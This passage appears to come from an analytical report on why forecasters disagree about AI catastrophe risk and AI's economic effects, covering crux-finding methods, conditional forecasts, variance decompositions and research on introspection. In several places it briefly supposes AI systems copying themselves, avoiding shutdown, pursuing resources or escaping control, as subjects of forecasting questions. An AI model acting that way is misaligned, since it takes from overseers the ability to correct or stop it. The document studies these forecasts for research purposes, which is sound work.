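The first is clearest in the forecasts. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". In follow-up interviews and rationales, sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

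The third explains some, but not most, of the gap. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 1% for the median sceptic. These forecasts differ by a factor of 32, while the groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170.

The groups' forecasts were closest for a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The broader definition explains much of this closeness, since the medians for the same outcomes before 2100 were already within a factor of five, at 35% and 7.6%. The longer period accounts for the rest, because the sceptics gave another 12% to the following century and 20% to the years from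 2200 to 3023.

These four disagreements remain candidate cruxes because FRI did not ask how much settling each one would change anyone's forecast. It found them by reading rationales and comparing unconditional forecasts.

One in-depth question, on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, did extend beyond 2030. The concerned participants' answers ranged from 15% to 75% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. This question also had the highest VOI for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum. Yet ten participants thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four thought it would make no difference. For the median pair, the answer would increase disagreement by about 5%. An analyst who looked only at the gap in probabilities would have chosen this question as the crux.

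### Can people give reliable conditional forecasts?

Some combinations of forecasts are incoherent. A sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% and gives an event a 1% chance can't coherently say that the event would raise their forecast to 15%. The event alone would then contribute 0.15% to the overall forecast, so their forecast if the event doesn't happen would have to be negative. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped only 13 answers for incoherence, about 2% of the total, but coherent answers can still be unreliable.

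Participants twice answered a question about whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%, well above its starting point. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which would make the disasters a reason to worry less. Individual answers in the second round ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people expected the disasters to provoke a strong response and others saw them as signs of what was coming.

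People may also misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would change their forecasts little, but several then lowered their forecasts substantially when politicians began to pay attention to AI. Researchers could check for this by asking people for new forecasts as each question resolves and comparing them with the earlier conditional ones.

A conditional forecast can reflect what an event would reveal as well as what it would cause. If governments pass strict AI laws by 2030, the laws might reduce risk, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took such evidence into account. That is the right approach for finding a crux, because people will respond to everything an event reveals. But the forecasts can't show whether passing the laws would be a good idea, because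 they don't isolate the laws' effects.

### When the wording is the problem

Two people can give different conditional forecasts because they imagine different events. If the question is whether an AI will resist shutdown, a concerned participant may picture an AI that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a test in which a model technically meets the criteria. They might react identically to any particular event and still appear to disagree about what a yes would mean.

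The METR question could resolve yes in different ways. One sceptic objected that models might have the three abilities "only barely", and that showing them in a test would not mean that any AI was using them in the world. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that a leading model needs specialised hardware, and argued that on one reading of the criteria, a model would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers. Asking forecasters how a question would most likely resolve yes would reveal some of these differences.

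Poor wording can also make an important idea look irrelevant. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same useful subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples had a VOI of zero for the median member of either group. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging. The METR question tests much the same idea and scored far higher. A VOI of zero is therefore evidence against a particular question, and researchers should try another wording before discarding the candidate crux behind it.

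The choice of judge matters too. A panel chosen by the concerned side was to decide whether anyone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The median sceptic's forecast was the same whichever way the panel decided, which could reflect doubts about the panel as much as about the theory.

### Why a 2030 deadline limits what a question can do

FRI wanted answers soon enough to be useful, but events before 2030 may reveal little about a risk that runs to 2100. A coherent sceptic must also consider any answer that would greatly raise their forecast unlikely. If their forecast is 0.1%, they can't give more than a 10% chance to an answer that would raise it to 1% or more, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%.

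A single question can do much to reconcile people who disagree a lot, if they disagree about whether the event it asks about will happen. For example, one question about economic growth would remove nearly all the disagreement between Alice and Bob, two imaginary forecasters in an example from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI staff suggest that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because if they did, they would already disagree less, but that doesn't follow when they disagree about whether the event will happen. The project's results suggest that such questions are rare in the AI debate, at least among those that resolve by 2030, but 22 people could easily have missed some.

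### Combining questions with conditional trees

FRI asked about each question separately, so readers can't add up the shares of disagreement that each one would remove. For example, an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown may also be able to write and deploy better AI software. Anyone who learned the answer to one question would then know much of the answer to the other.

Suppose the concerned forecaster in the earlier example, who puts the risk at 20%, considers a second event. They think it has a 90% chance of happening if the first event happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and that it has no other bearing on the risk. A question about the second event looks useful on its own, because a yes would move the forecast to 26.1% and a no would move it to 15.6%. But it adds nothing once the forecaster knows whether the first event happened.

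In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to represent such connections. Using AI risk as a case study, they asked experts to produce simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that give the probability of each event depending on whether others have happened. In a tree, a forecaster can give one probability for catastrophe if both events happen and another if only the first does. Comparing the two would show that the second question in the example is redundant. A tree can also reveal two questions that matter only in combination, like the pair of disagreements in the Dutch merger study that reduced variance much more together than separately.

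The number of branches grows quickly. Five yes-or-no questions produce 32 combinations of answers, many of them so unlikely that forecasters will have little idea what they would predict in those cases. Researchers can keep a tree small by adding a question only on branches where its answer would still change somebody's forecast.

### Using AI to propose and score questions

At ten minutes per conditional forecast, testing all 250 original ideas would have taken each participant about 42 hours, more than the median concerned participant spent on the whole project. FRI's staff therefore had to choose which ideas to test, and may have discarded better cruxes than the ones they kept.

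A language model could help by drafting many versions of a question, pointing out ambiguous terms, and estimating which versions are worth people's time. *CruxBench*, from 2026, tests language models on this kind of work. Because it counts any subquestion that would shift beliefs as a crux, it is closer to measuring VOI than VOD. The 2026 work by Reber and colleagues on models' own forecasts is closer to VOD, since it looks for premises that differ between runs. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe using AI in a scientific dispute unrelated to AI risk.

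A model can also supply all the probabilities and calculate both scores within seconds, but those scores would be based on the model's own forecasts or its predictions of other people's. A model given many sceptics' rationales might predict that METR's findings would alarm them, because sceptics often write that they want real-world evidence. But Blake, the sceptic in the median pair, would move only from 0.20% to 0.22%. Researchers can use a model's scores to decide which questions to ask first, but they still need the forecasters' own answers to tell whether a candidate is a crux.

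## Separating disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects

Besides testing whether one event is a crux, conditional forecasts can help show why people disagree about AI's effect on the economy. These people may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what effects the same AI would have. Evidence about AI's abilities should reduce the first kind of disagreement, but the second could persist even after they have seen the same systems arrive.

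In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues quote his explanation: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ much less over how fast businesses will adopt AI, or how well its output can replace human services. But Karger and colleagues asked people for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and reached the opposite conclusion.

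### An example with two forecasters

Suppose Nina and Omar both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. Nina gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks growth would then be 3%. Omar gives it a 20% chance and thinks growth would be 8%. Their overall forecasts are

Nina: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.1%

Omar: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%.

The two forecasts differ by 1.1 percentage points. If both forecasters gave rapid progress a 15% chance but kept their own views of its effects, they would forecast growth of 2.15% and 2.9%, a gap of 0.75 points. If they instead kept their own probabilities but both expected 5.5% growth under rapid progress, they would forecast 2.35% and 2.7%, a gap of 0.35 points. Agreeing about the effects would therefore close about twice as much of the gap as agreeing about the chance of rapid progress.

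### How the variance decomposition works

A survey has many forecasters, and each of them is also unsure what will happen. Karger and colleagues therefore split the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, of everyone's forecasts pooled together. Imagine picking a forecaster *I* at random, then a scenario *R* (rapid or not) using that person's probabilities, then an outcome *Y* from the range that person expects in that scenario. With E for an average, the total variance is

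Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *R*]).

The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty once they know the scenario. The second is how far forecasters' expectations differ when they all assume the same scenario, which is disagreement about effects. The third is how much the outcome depends on which scenario occurs. It still mixes two things, so it has to be split again. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the pooled average outcomes with and without rapid progress, and *pᵢ* is forecaster *i*'s probability of rapid progress, the third term equals

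(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² × E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] + (*m*₁ − *m*₀)² × Var(*pᵢ*).

The left-hand part is forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The right-hand part, disagreement about AI progress, is large only if forecasters give rapid progress very different probabilities and the scenario makes a big difference to the outcome.

For five of the outcomes, respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each set and calculated each person's implied forecast for slow or moderate progress. Some answers implied a negative variance for that case, which is impossible, so the researchers dropped them. This removed 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, and a larger share of the public's.

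The method does not rule out Cunningham's answer. In an example from the paper's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 10%, but their growth forecasts for each scenario are fairly similar. Disagreement about progress accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for only 3%.

### What the survey found

The table shows the percentage of the variance from disagreement about effects, and then the percentage from disagreement about AI progress. The rest comes from forecasters' own uncertainty.

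| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth, 2030 | 16.1 / 0.3 | 14.3 / 0.5 | 10.8 / 0.5 | 17.5 / 0.8 |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 19.4 / 0.3 | 31.1 / 0.4 | 18.2 / 0.3 | 29.2 / 0.3 |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 11.6 / 0.2 | 15.5 / 0.2 | 15.4 / 0.3 | 22.3 / 0.1 |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 39.7 / 0.2 | 61.7 / 0.7 | 25.4 / 0.2 | 40.9 / 0.2 |
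| Median household income, 2030 | 7.0 / 0.0 | 12.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.0 | 13.6 / 0.2 |
| Median household income, 2050 | 32.1 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 0.2 | 41.2 / 0.1 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 15.3 / 0.2 | 14.0 / 0.5 | 12.2 / 0.1 | 14.8 / 0.3 |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 25.3 / 0.1 | 30.5 / 0.1 | 11.7 / 0.0 | 30.2 / 0.5 |
| Wealth share of richest 10%, 2030 | 13.8 / 0.5 | 16.1 / 0.5 | 18.5 / 0.2 | 16.5 / 0.4 |
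| Wealth share of richest 10%, 2050 | 19.0 / 0.1 | 18.1 / 0.3 | 28.9 / 0.1 | 22.4 / 0.4 |

Disagreement about progress never exceeds 0.8%. For economists' growth forecasts, simple arithmetic explains why. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median forecast was 3.3% growth under rapid progress and roughly 2.3% otherwise. An economist who raised the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% would therefore raise their overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points.

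The ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 still exaggerates how much more the effects matter. Applied to Nina and Omar, the same formula makes disagreement about effects 18 times as large as disagreement about progress, although effects account for only about twice as much of the gap between their forecasts. This happens because variance squares every difference, and because the formula measures disagreement within the rapid scenario without adjusting for how little an unlikely scenario affects overall forecasts. Converting the published shares into differences between economists' overall growth forecasts for 2030 gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 percentage points from effects and 0.08 from the chance of rapid progress, a ratio of about six to one.

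Separating slow from moderate progress narrows the ratio further. The decomposition treats them as a single scenario, but economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, with quartiles of 16.8% and 60%. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the formula counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, a gap of 0.6 points. Judging from the quartiles, economists' probabilities of slow progress have a standard deviation of about 30 points. Multiplying the gap by that standard deviation gives about 0.2 points of disagreement that belongs under AI progress, leaving a little over 0.4 for effects. By this rough calculation, effects seem to matter about twice as much as progress to economists' forecasts for 2030, not 50 times as much.

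### Whether the written reasons agree

The economists' rationales broadly match the numbers. The economists cite slow adoption, historical growth rates, demographic change and political obstacles. These reasons all concern the economy, and Karger and colleagues argue that economists would hold such views whatever AI scenario they assumed.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey asked about AI progress in a separate question, so people explaining a growth forecast had less reason to discuss it. A reason that many people give may also be one that everyone shares, in which case it doesn't explain why their forecasts differ. The rationales show that economists think mainly about the economy when they forecast growth, but they could still disagree mainly about AI.

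The written rationales are more useful than the decomposition for working out what "disagreement about effects" consists of, since the decomposition gives only one number for it. According to Karger and colleagues, economists who agree about the likelihood of rapid progress still differ about how quickly AI will spread, whether new jobs will replace lost ones, how long productivity gains will lag behind adoption, and how governments will respond. The survey did not ask for forecasts conditional on any of these four candidate cruxes, so it doesn't show which matters most.

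Two comparisons support the conclusion without relying on the formula. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. LEAP's panel also answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the main survey's figure, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. For 2050 it was 3.0% in LEAP and 2.5% in the main survey. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the same economists changed their minds about AI.

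### The case for Cunningham

Cunningham's notes on the published forecasts show how much each one depends on its assumptions about what AI can do. Daron Acemoglu, who estimates 0.07 points a year, assumed that AI can affect 20% of tasks in the American economy and that companies will profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. Researchers at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund use the same framework in their forecasts for Europe. Goldman Sachs, which expects 1.5 points, assumed that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and left out robots. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI will be able to do all work within 20 years, which in their model raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year.

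Much of the range, but probably not all of it, would disappear if these economists all assumed the same AI. Acemoglu's formula gives a total gain of 0.71% over ten years from automating 4.6% of tasks. Scaling it up to every task gives about 15%, or 1.4% a year. The formula uses a 27% saving in labour costs, a figure based on existing AI. If AI saved all of those costs, the gain would be about 57%, or 4.6% a year, still far below 18%. Acemoglu's method is meant for small changes, so these numbers are only rough. But they suggest that the models also differ in their economics, particularly over whether growth reinforces itself as investment adds more machines that can do people's work.

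It isn't always clear whether an assumption is about AI progress or its effects. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's framework and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his result. Part of the difference comes from the share of tasks that companies can profitably automate, which depends on what AI can do, what it costs and how companies organise work. Karger and colleagues counted an ability as achieved only if AI matched people on cost and reliability, and told respondents that regulation or social norms might still delay its use. Someone who separated progress from effects differently would attribute different shares of the disagreement to each, even if the forecasters' beliefs were the same. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces a similar range of forecasts to three specific assumptions instead of using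 the two-way split, and each assumption implies predictions that people can already test.

The timing of the survey's questions also makes it more likely to find disagreement about effects than about AI progress. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth question for "2030" covers average growth from 2025 to 2029, and the participation question is about the beginning of 2030. AI that arrives late in 2030 can't affect either outcome, so disagreement about whether it will arrive should have little effect on the forecasts.

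The 2050 forecasts have the opposite problem, because the scenarios describe AI progress only up to 2030. Suppose two economists both expect moderate progress by 2030, and both think growth will rise from 2.5% to 6% once AI can do most work. One expects AI to reach that point by 2040 and the other not before 2060. They will forecast 6% and 2.5% for the late 2040s, and the decomposition will attribute the 3.5-point gap to disagreement about AI's effects, even though they disagree only about when AI will be able to do most work.

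The results are consistent with this being common. Disagreement about effects makes up a larger share of the variance in 2050 than in 2030 in 19 of the 20 comparisons in the table, and for AI experts' forecasts of labour-force participation it rises from 15.5% to 61.7%. People may also disagree more about how an economy will adapt over 25 years than over five, and some evidence supports this. Economists differ more about growth in 2050 when they assume that AI already surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The standard deviation of their expected growth works out at about 1.8 points under this rapid progress and 0.8 otherwise. If later AI progress were the main source of disagreement, they should differ less under rapid progress. But "rapid" leaves open how far AI will go after 2030, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

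Respondents could also picture different AI within one scenario. The rapid scenario combines research, coding, writing and robotics, and it has no upper limit. If Nina imagined AI that barely qualified and Omar imagined AI far beyond the threshold, the five-point difference in their growth forecasts could come entirely from their assumptions about capability. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but note that respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That makes very different readings less likely, but it is little guide to how far each person departed. A short rationale about GDP is also unlikely to describe in detail the AI its writer imagined.

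Finally, the two sides are explaining disagreements among different groups of people. Cunningham compares published estimates, including model results that their own creators doubt. Ege Erdil, who led the work on the model that produced 30% growth, has said he does not expect it in the United States in the next ten years. The survey's final sample had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, and the highest median growth forecast from any group was 5.3%, from the AI experts for 2050 under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI. Their finding is therefore convincing about what divides economists in the near term, but less so for 2050. It can't show what divides a typical economist from someone who expects explosive growth, and Cunningham may well be right about that disagreement.

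A follow-up survey could test this by asking what AI will be able to do in 2040 as well as 2030, and then asking for 2050 forecasts that assume a particular answer. It would also need to recruit people who expect growth above 10%.

### Disagreement and uncertainty in LEAP

In the economic survey, between 60% and 93% of the variance in forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists, depending on the outcome and year. Economists with different views of AI's effects often gave overlapping ranges, so an outcome near the middle would not surprise either side.

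Murphy and colleagues split the variance in LEAP's first three surveys more simply, into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Across all the questions that asked for a range, disagreement accounted for 51% and uncertainty for 49%. Among the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

Experts forecast what percentage of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of their median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%, nearly as wide as the disagreement across the panel. Individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it made up 41% for 2030 and 48% for 2040, so disagreement does not always account for more of the variance at later dates.

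Disagreement probably accounts for a larger share in LEAP because many of its questions concern things with little historical data, such as sales of AI-discovered drugs. GDP growth and labour-force participation have decades of data. The economic survey displayed these data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some forecasters kept their forecasts too close to those figures. The two surveys also asked for different percentiles, and both sets of results depend on the curves the researchers fitted.

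A forecast of assisted work hours depends on both AI progress and its effects, so LEAP's split can't show which of the two experts disagree about. LEAP does offer some evidence on who disagrees. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists in pairs, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, not many more than the 5% expected by chance. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be within each profession, so comparing economists' rationales with computer scientists' would probably miss it.

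The rationales contain the same mixture of disagreement and doubt. One LEAP expert attributed their forecasts to "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives". One narrative was that people have overhyped AI and that developers will run out of good training data. The other was that people cling to the idea that intelligence belongs only to humans or other living things. Coders would find the drivers of both camps in this rationale, and sorting the expert into the high or low group would hide that they were weighing both sides of the debate.

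## Whether the reasons written down are the reasons that drive the forecast

Tagging, argument mining and causal mapping all depend on forecasters knowing the reasons for their forecasts and writing them down. But someone might settle on 5% because a respected colleague did, and only then look for arguments that fit. An analyst who searched that rationale for cruxes would miss the colleague's influence, even if the rationale were sincere and well argued.

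A reason is operative if refuting it would change the forecast, and decorative if it wouldn't. A reason can be operative even if the forecast didn't originally come from it. For example, a forecaster may borrow 5% from a colleague and later rely on an argument about how hard it would be to kill everyone. If refuting that argument would now raise their forecast, the argument is operative.

### Why people may misreport their reasons

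The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

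Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause it. In an experiment that supports this, participants read a job application and rated the applicant, while the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants' accounts of how these details affected their rating of her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. The correlation was −0.31 for their rating of how much they liked her. People who never saw the application and only guessed how such details would influence a reader were about as accurate as the participants on both ratings. An accurate explanation is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger could have supplied it. Someone who knows only that an economist expects 2.5% growth could probably guess that the economist's stated reason is slow adoption.

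People can also misreport what influences their predictions. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students predicted how people would behave on average in three experiments, and some first learned what one participant had done. This information strongly influenced some predictions and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. Similarly, few people in FRI's earlier survey would have listed the answer format among their reasons, though it had a large effect on their estimates of extinction risk.

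People will even defend choices they did not make. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* describes experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces and researchers then show them the other face as if they had chosen it. Participants who miss the switch explain why they prefer the face they rejected. Researchers have found the same effect with political preferences and economic decisions.

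These results have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The stockings were also identical, so participants had no good reason to choose one over another, and something trivial had to decide it. A forecaster who spends an hour on a question has more to report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds the philosophical objection that the position of the stockings caused people's decision process but wasn't part of it, so people could miss it and still describe their thinking correctly. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help someone looking for cruxes, who needs to know what would change the forecast.

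Rosenberg and colleagues cite a related theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. On this view, people easily find support for what they already believe and scrutinise it lightly, but examine other people's arguments more carefully. A written rationale would then be more a case for the forecast than a record of how the forecaster reached it, especially in the XPT, where FRI wanted rationales that would persuade. The theory also implies that people who disagree should learn from arguing with each other. FRI's participants mostly did not learn from each other, but nobody in that debate could prove to the others that an answer was correct.

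### Inferring reasons from many judgements

Researchers can also infer people's reasons from their behaviour. In policy capturing, a person judges many cases that differ in known ways, and the researcher finds the weights that best reproduce those judgements. If each case has features *x*₁ to *xₖ*, the simplest model is

judgement = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₖxₖ*,

where *b* is a constant and a large *w*₁ means that the person's judgements depended heavily on the first feature. The person separately reports how much each feature mattered, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights.

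Slovic (1968) tested this with two stockbrokers in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*. Broker A named 11 factors as the minimum he needed to recommend a share and gave an elaborate rationale for each. Each factor had two levels, which made 2,048 possible companies, and the brokers rated a balanced set of 128. Only six of the 11 factors had a significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings, though six combinations of factors also had significant effects. Broker A had recommended Broker B as someone who chose shares in a similar way, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

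Each broker then divided 100 points among the factors by importance. Broker A's points came very close to the weights Slovic calculated, and Broker B's were less accurate. When Slovic used a different measure of importance, based on the square of each effect, neither broker's points matched it well. How well people seem to understand their own judgments can therefore depend on which statistic the researcher chooses.

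Slovic also showed Broker A graphs of some of the combinations. In one, he had preferred high dividends when profit margins were falling and low dividends when they were rising. He gave the sensible explanation that a high dividend compensates for poor earnings, while a growing company should reinvest its money. He may have been recalling how he had judged the shares, or he may have thought of the explanation only after seeing the graph.

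In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) found that, on average, only four of the 12 or 13 available facts about a patient influenced a family doctor's decisions. The doctors agreed with each other more in the policies they described than in the policies their decisions revealed. If forecasters are like these doctors, their rationales will make them look more alike than they are, and some cruxes will not appear in the text. The doctors' descriptions also matched the information they chose to look at better than they matched the information they used, so a rationale may partly list what a forecaster looked up.

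Other studies found that stated and inferred weights agreed well. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reviewed many of them and rejected the more pessimistic conclusion of a 1971 review.

The best recent evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. For a typical participant, the reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes had predicted 0.44.

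Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study another person's choices and estimate that person's weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who made the choices knew something that the observers could not learn from those choices. About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the other participants' average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

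People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% picked the right one of six methods. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No measured trait reliably predicted it, including how much insight people felt they had. A forecaster's confidence in their own explanation is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

These participants also had an easier task than AI forecasters. Every relevant feature was on the screen, and the researchers told them in advance to notice how they chose. Someone forecasting the year 2100 has to decide which features matter, so their account of their reasons will probably be less accurate.

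### Policy capturing for AI forecasts

LEAP can't infer weights in this way because it asks each person five or six different questions per survey. Policy capturing would need many forecasts of the same outcome in different imagined circumstances. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities of catastrophe by 2100:

| What has happened by 2030 | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Neither event | 10% |
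| METR finds dangerous abilities | 20% |
| Governments sign a strict AI treaty | 9% |
| Both events | 18% |

In natural log odds, METR's finding raises the forecast by 0.81 without a treaty and 0.80 with one, while the treaty lowers it by 0.12 or 0.13. METR's finding accounts for about 87% of the combined size of the two effects. A rationale that gave the two events equal space, or a forecaster who gave them 50 points each, would greatly overstate the treaty's importance.

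A realistic study might include six events, which produce 64 scenarios. A balanced half of those is enough to estimate the effects of each event and of all 15 pairs, provided that combinations of three or more events don't matter. At two minutes per scenario, the 32 scenarios would take about an hour. The researchers would have to choose events that could plausibly occur together, and forecasters would need a way to enter very small probabilities accurately.

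Forecasters should also answer some scenarios twice, because inconsistent answers can look like poor self-knowledge. If the inferred weights have a reliability of 0.7 and the reported weights 0.8, the expected correlation between them is only √(0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.75, even for someone with perfect insight.

The results could be useful in themselves. According to Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), showing people the weights behind their own judgements has helped to resolve disagreements. But the method can detect only influences that the researcher includes. If nobody thinks to vary what a forecaster's colleagues believe, the method will miss their influence.

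### Arguments that people understood and did not adopt

FRI's adversarial collaboration offers indirect evidence on whether written reasons drive AI forecasts. Both groups could summarise the other's case, yet eight weeks of discussion hardly changed their forecasts, and several participants who did change theirs credited outside events. The written arguments may have had little influence on the forecasts. Alternatively, participants may have already heard the best counterarguments and allowed for them, in which case their reasons could have driven their forecasts even though the discussion changed little.

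The groups may also have understood each other less well than their summaries suggested. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The omission mattered because the two groups treated different outcomes as the default. If extinction requires ten things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival requires ten things to go right, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the probability of extinction is about 65%. A forecaster may argue at length about the individual steps without defending the choice of default.

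Each group also expected to learn a great deal from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people might conform to those around them, or might infer that trusted peers would change their minds only after learning something new. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely but could not tell the two apart. An experiment could test this by telling some forecasters only that their peers had changed their forecasts, and telling others the reasons as well. The peers' reasons should affect how much forecasters change their own forecasts if they are drawing an inference, while keeping answers private should reduce the change if they are conforming.

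### Selection, unfamiliarity and worldview

Selection could produce much of the difference between the groups before anyone writes a rationale. People who find the case for AI risk convincing are more likely to work on AI safety, and many of the concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. The arguments they write down may still be the real reasons for their forecasts, since the same arguments may have drawn them into the field. But selection makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

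Perhaps sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, mostly academics, and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of the people who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 41% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject at least fairly well.

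Field argues that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlations are consistent with this but modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry about AI may also lead people to read about safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

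Field also directly tested the effect of reading. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about technological risks, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism. FRI ran a stronger test, in which sceptics spent weeks reading and discussing, and their forecasts stayed almost unchanged.

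Third, the groups may differ in worldview. Field's respondents tended to see future AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that might escape control, and these outlooks correlated with many of their other beliefs. In FRI's project, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

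Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One said it would count as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, and might otherwise be special pleading. Another thought it followed from the position itself, because anyone who predicts a break with precedent needs a theory of why the future will be different, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why people make them.

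Personality might also matter. FRI noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. But it did not measure personality, and it paid the two groups to do somewhat different work.

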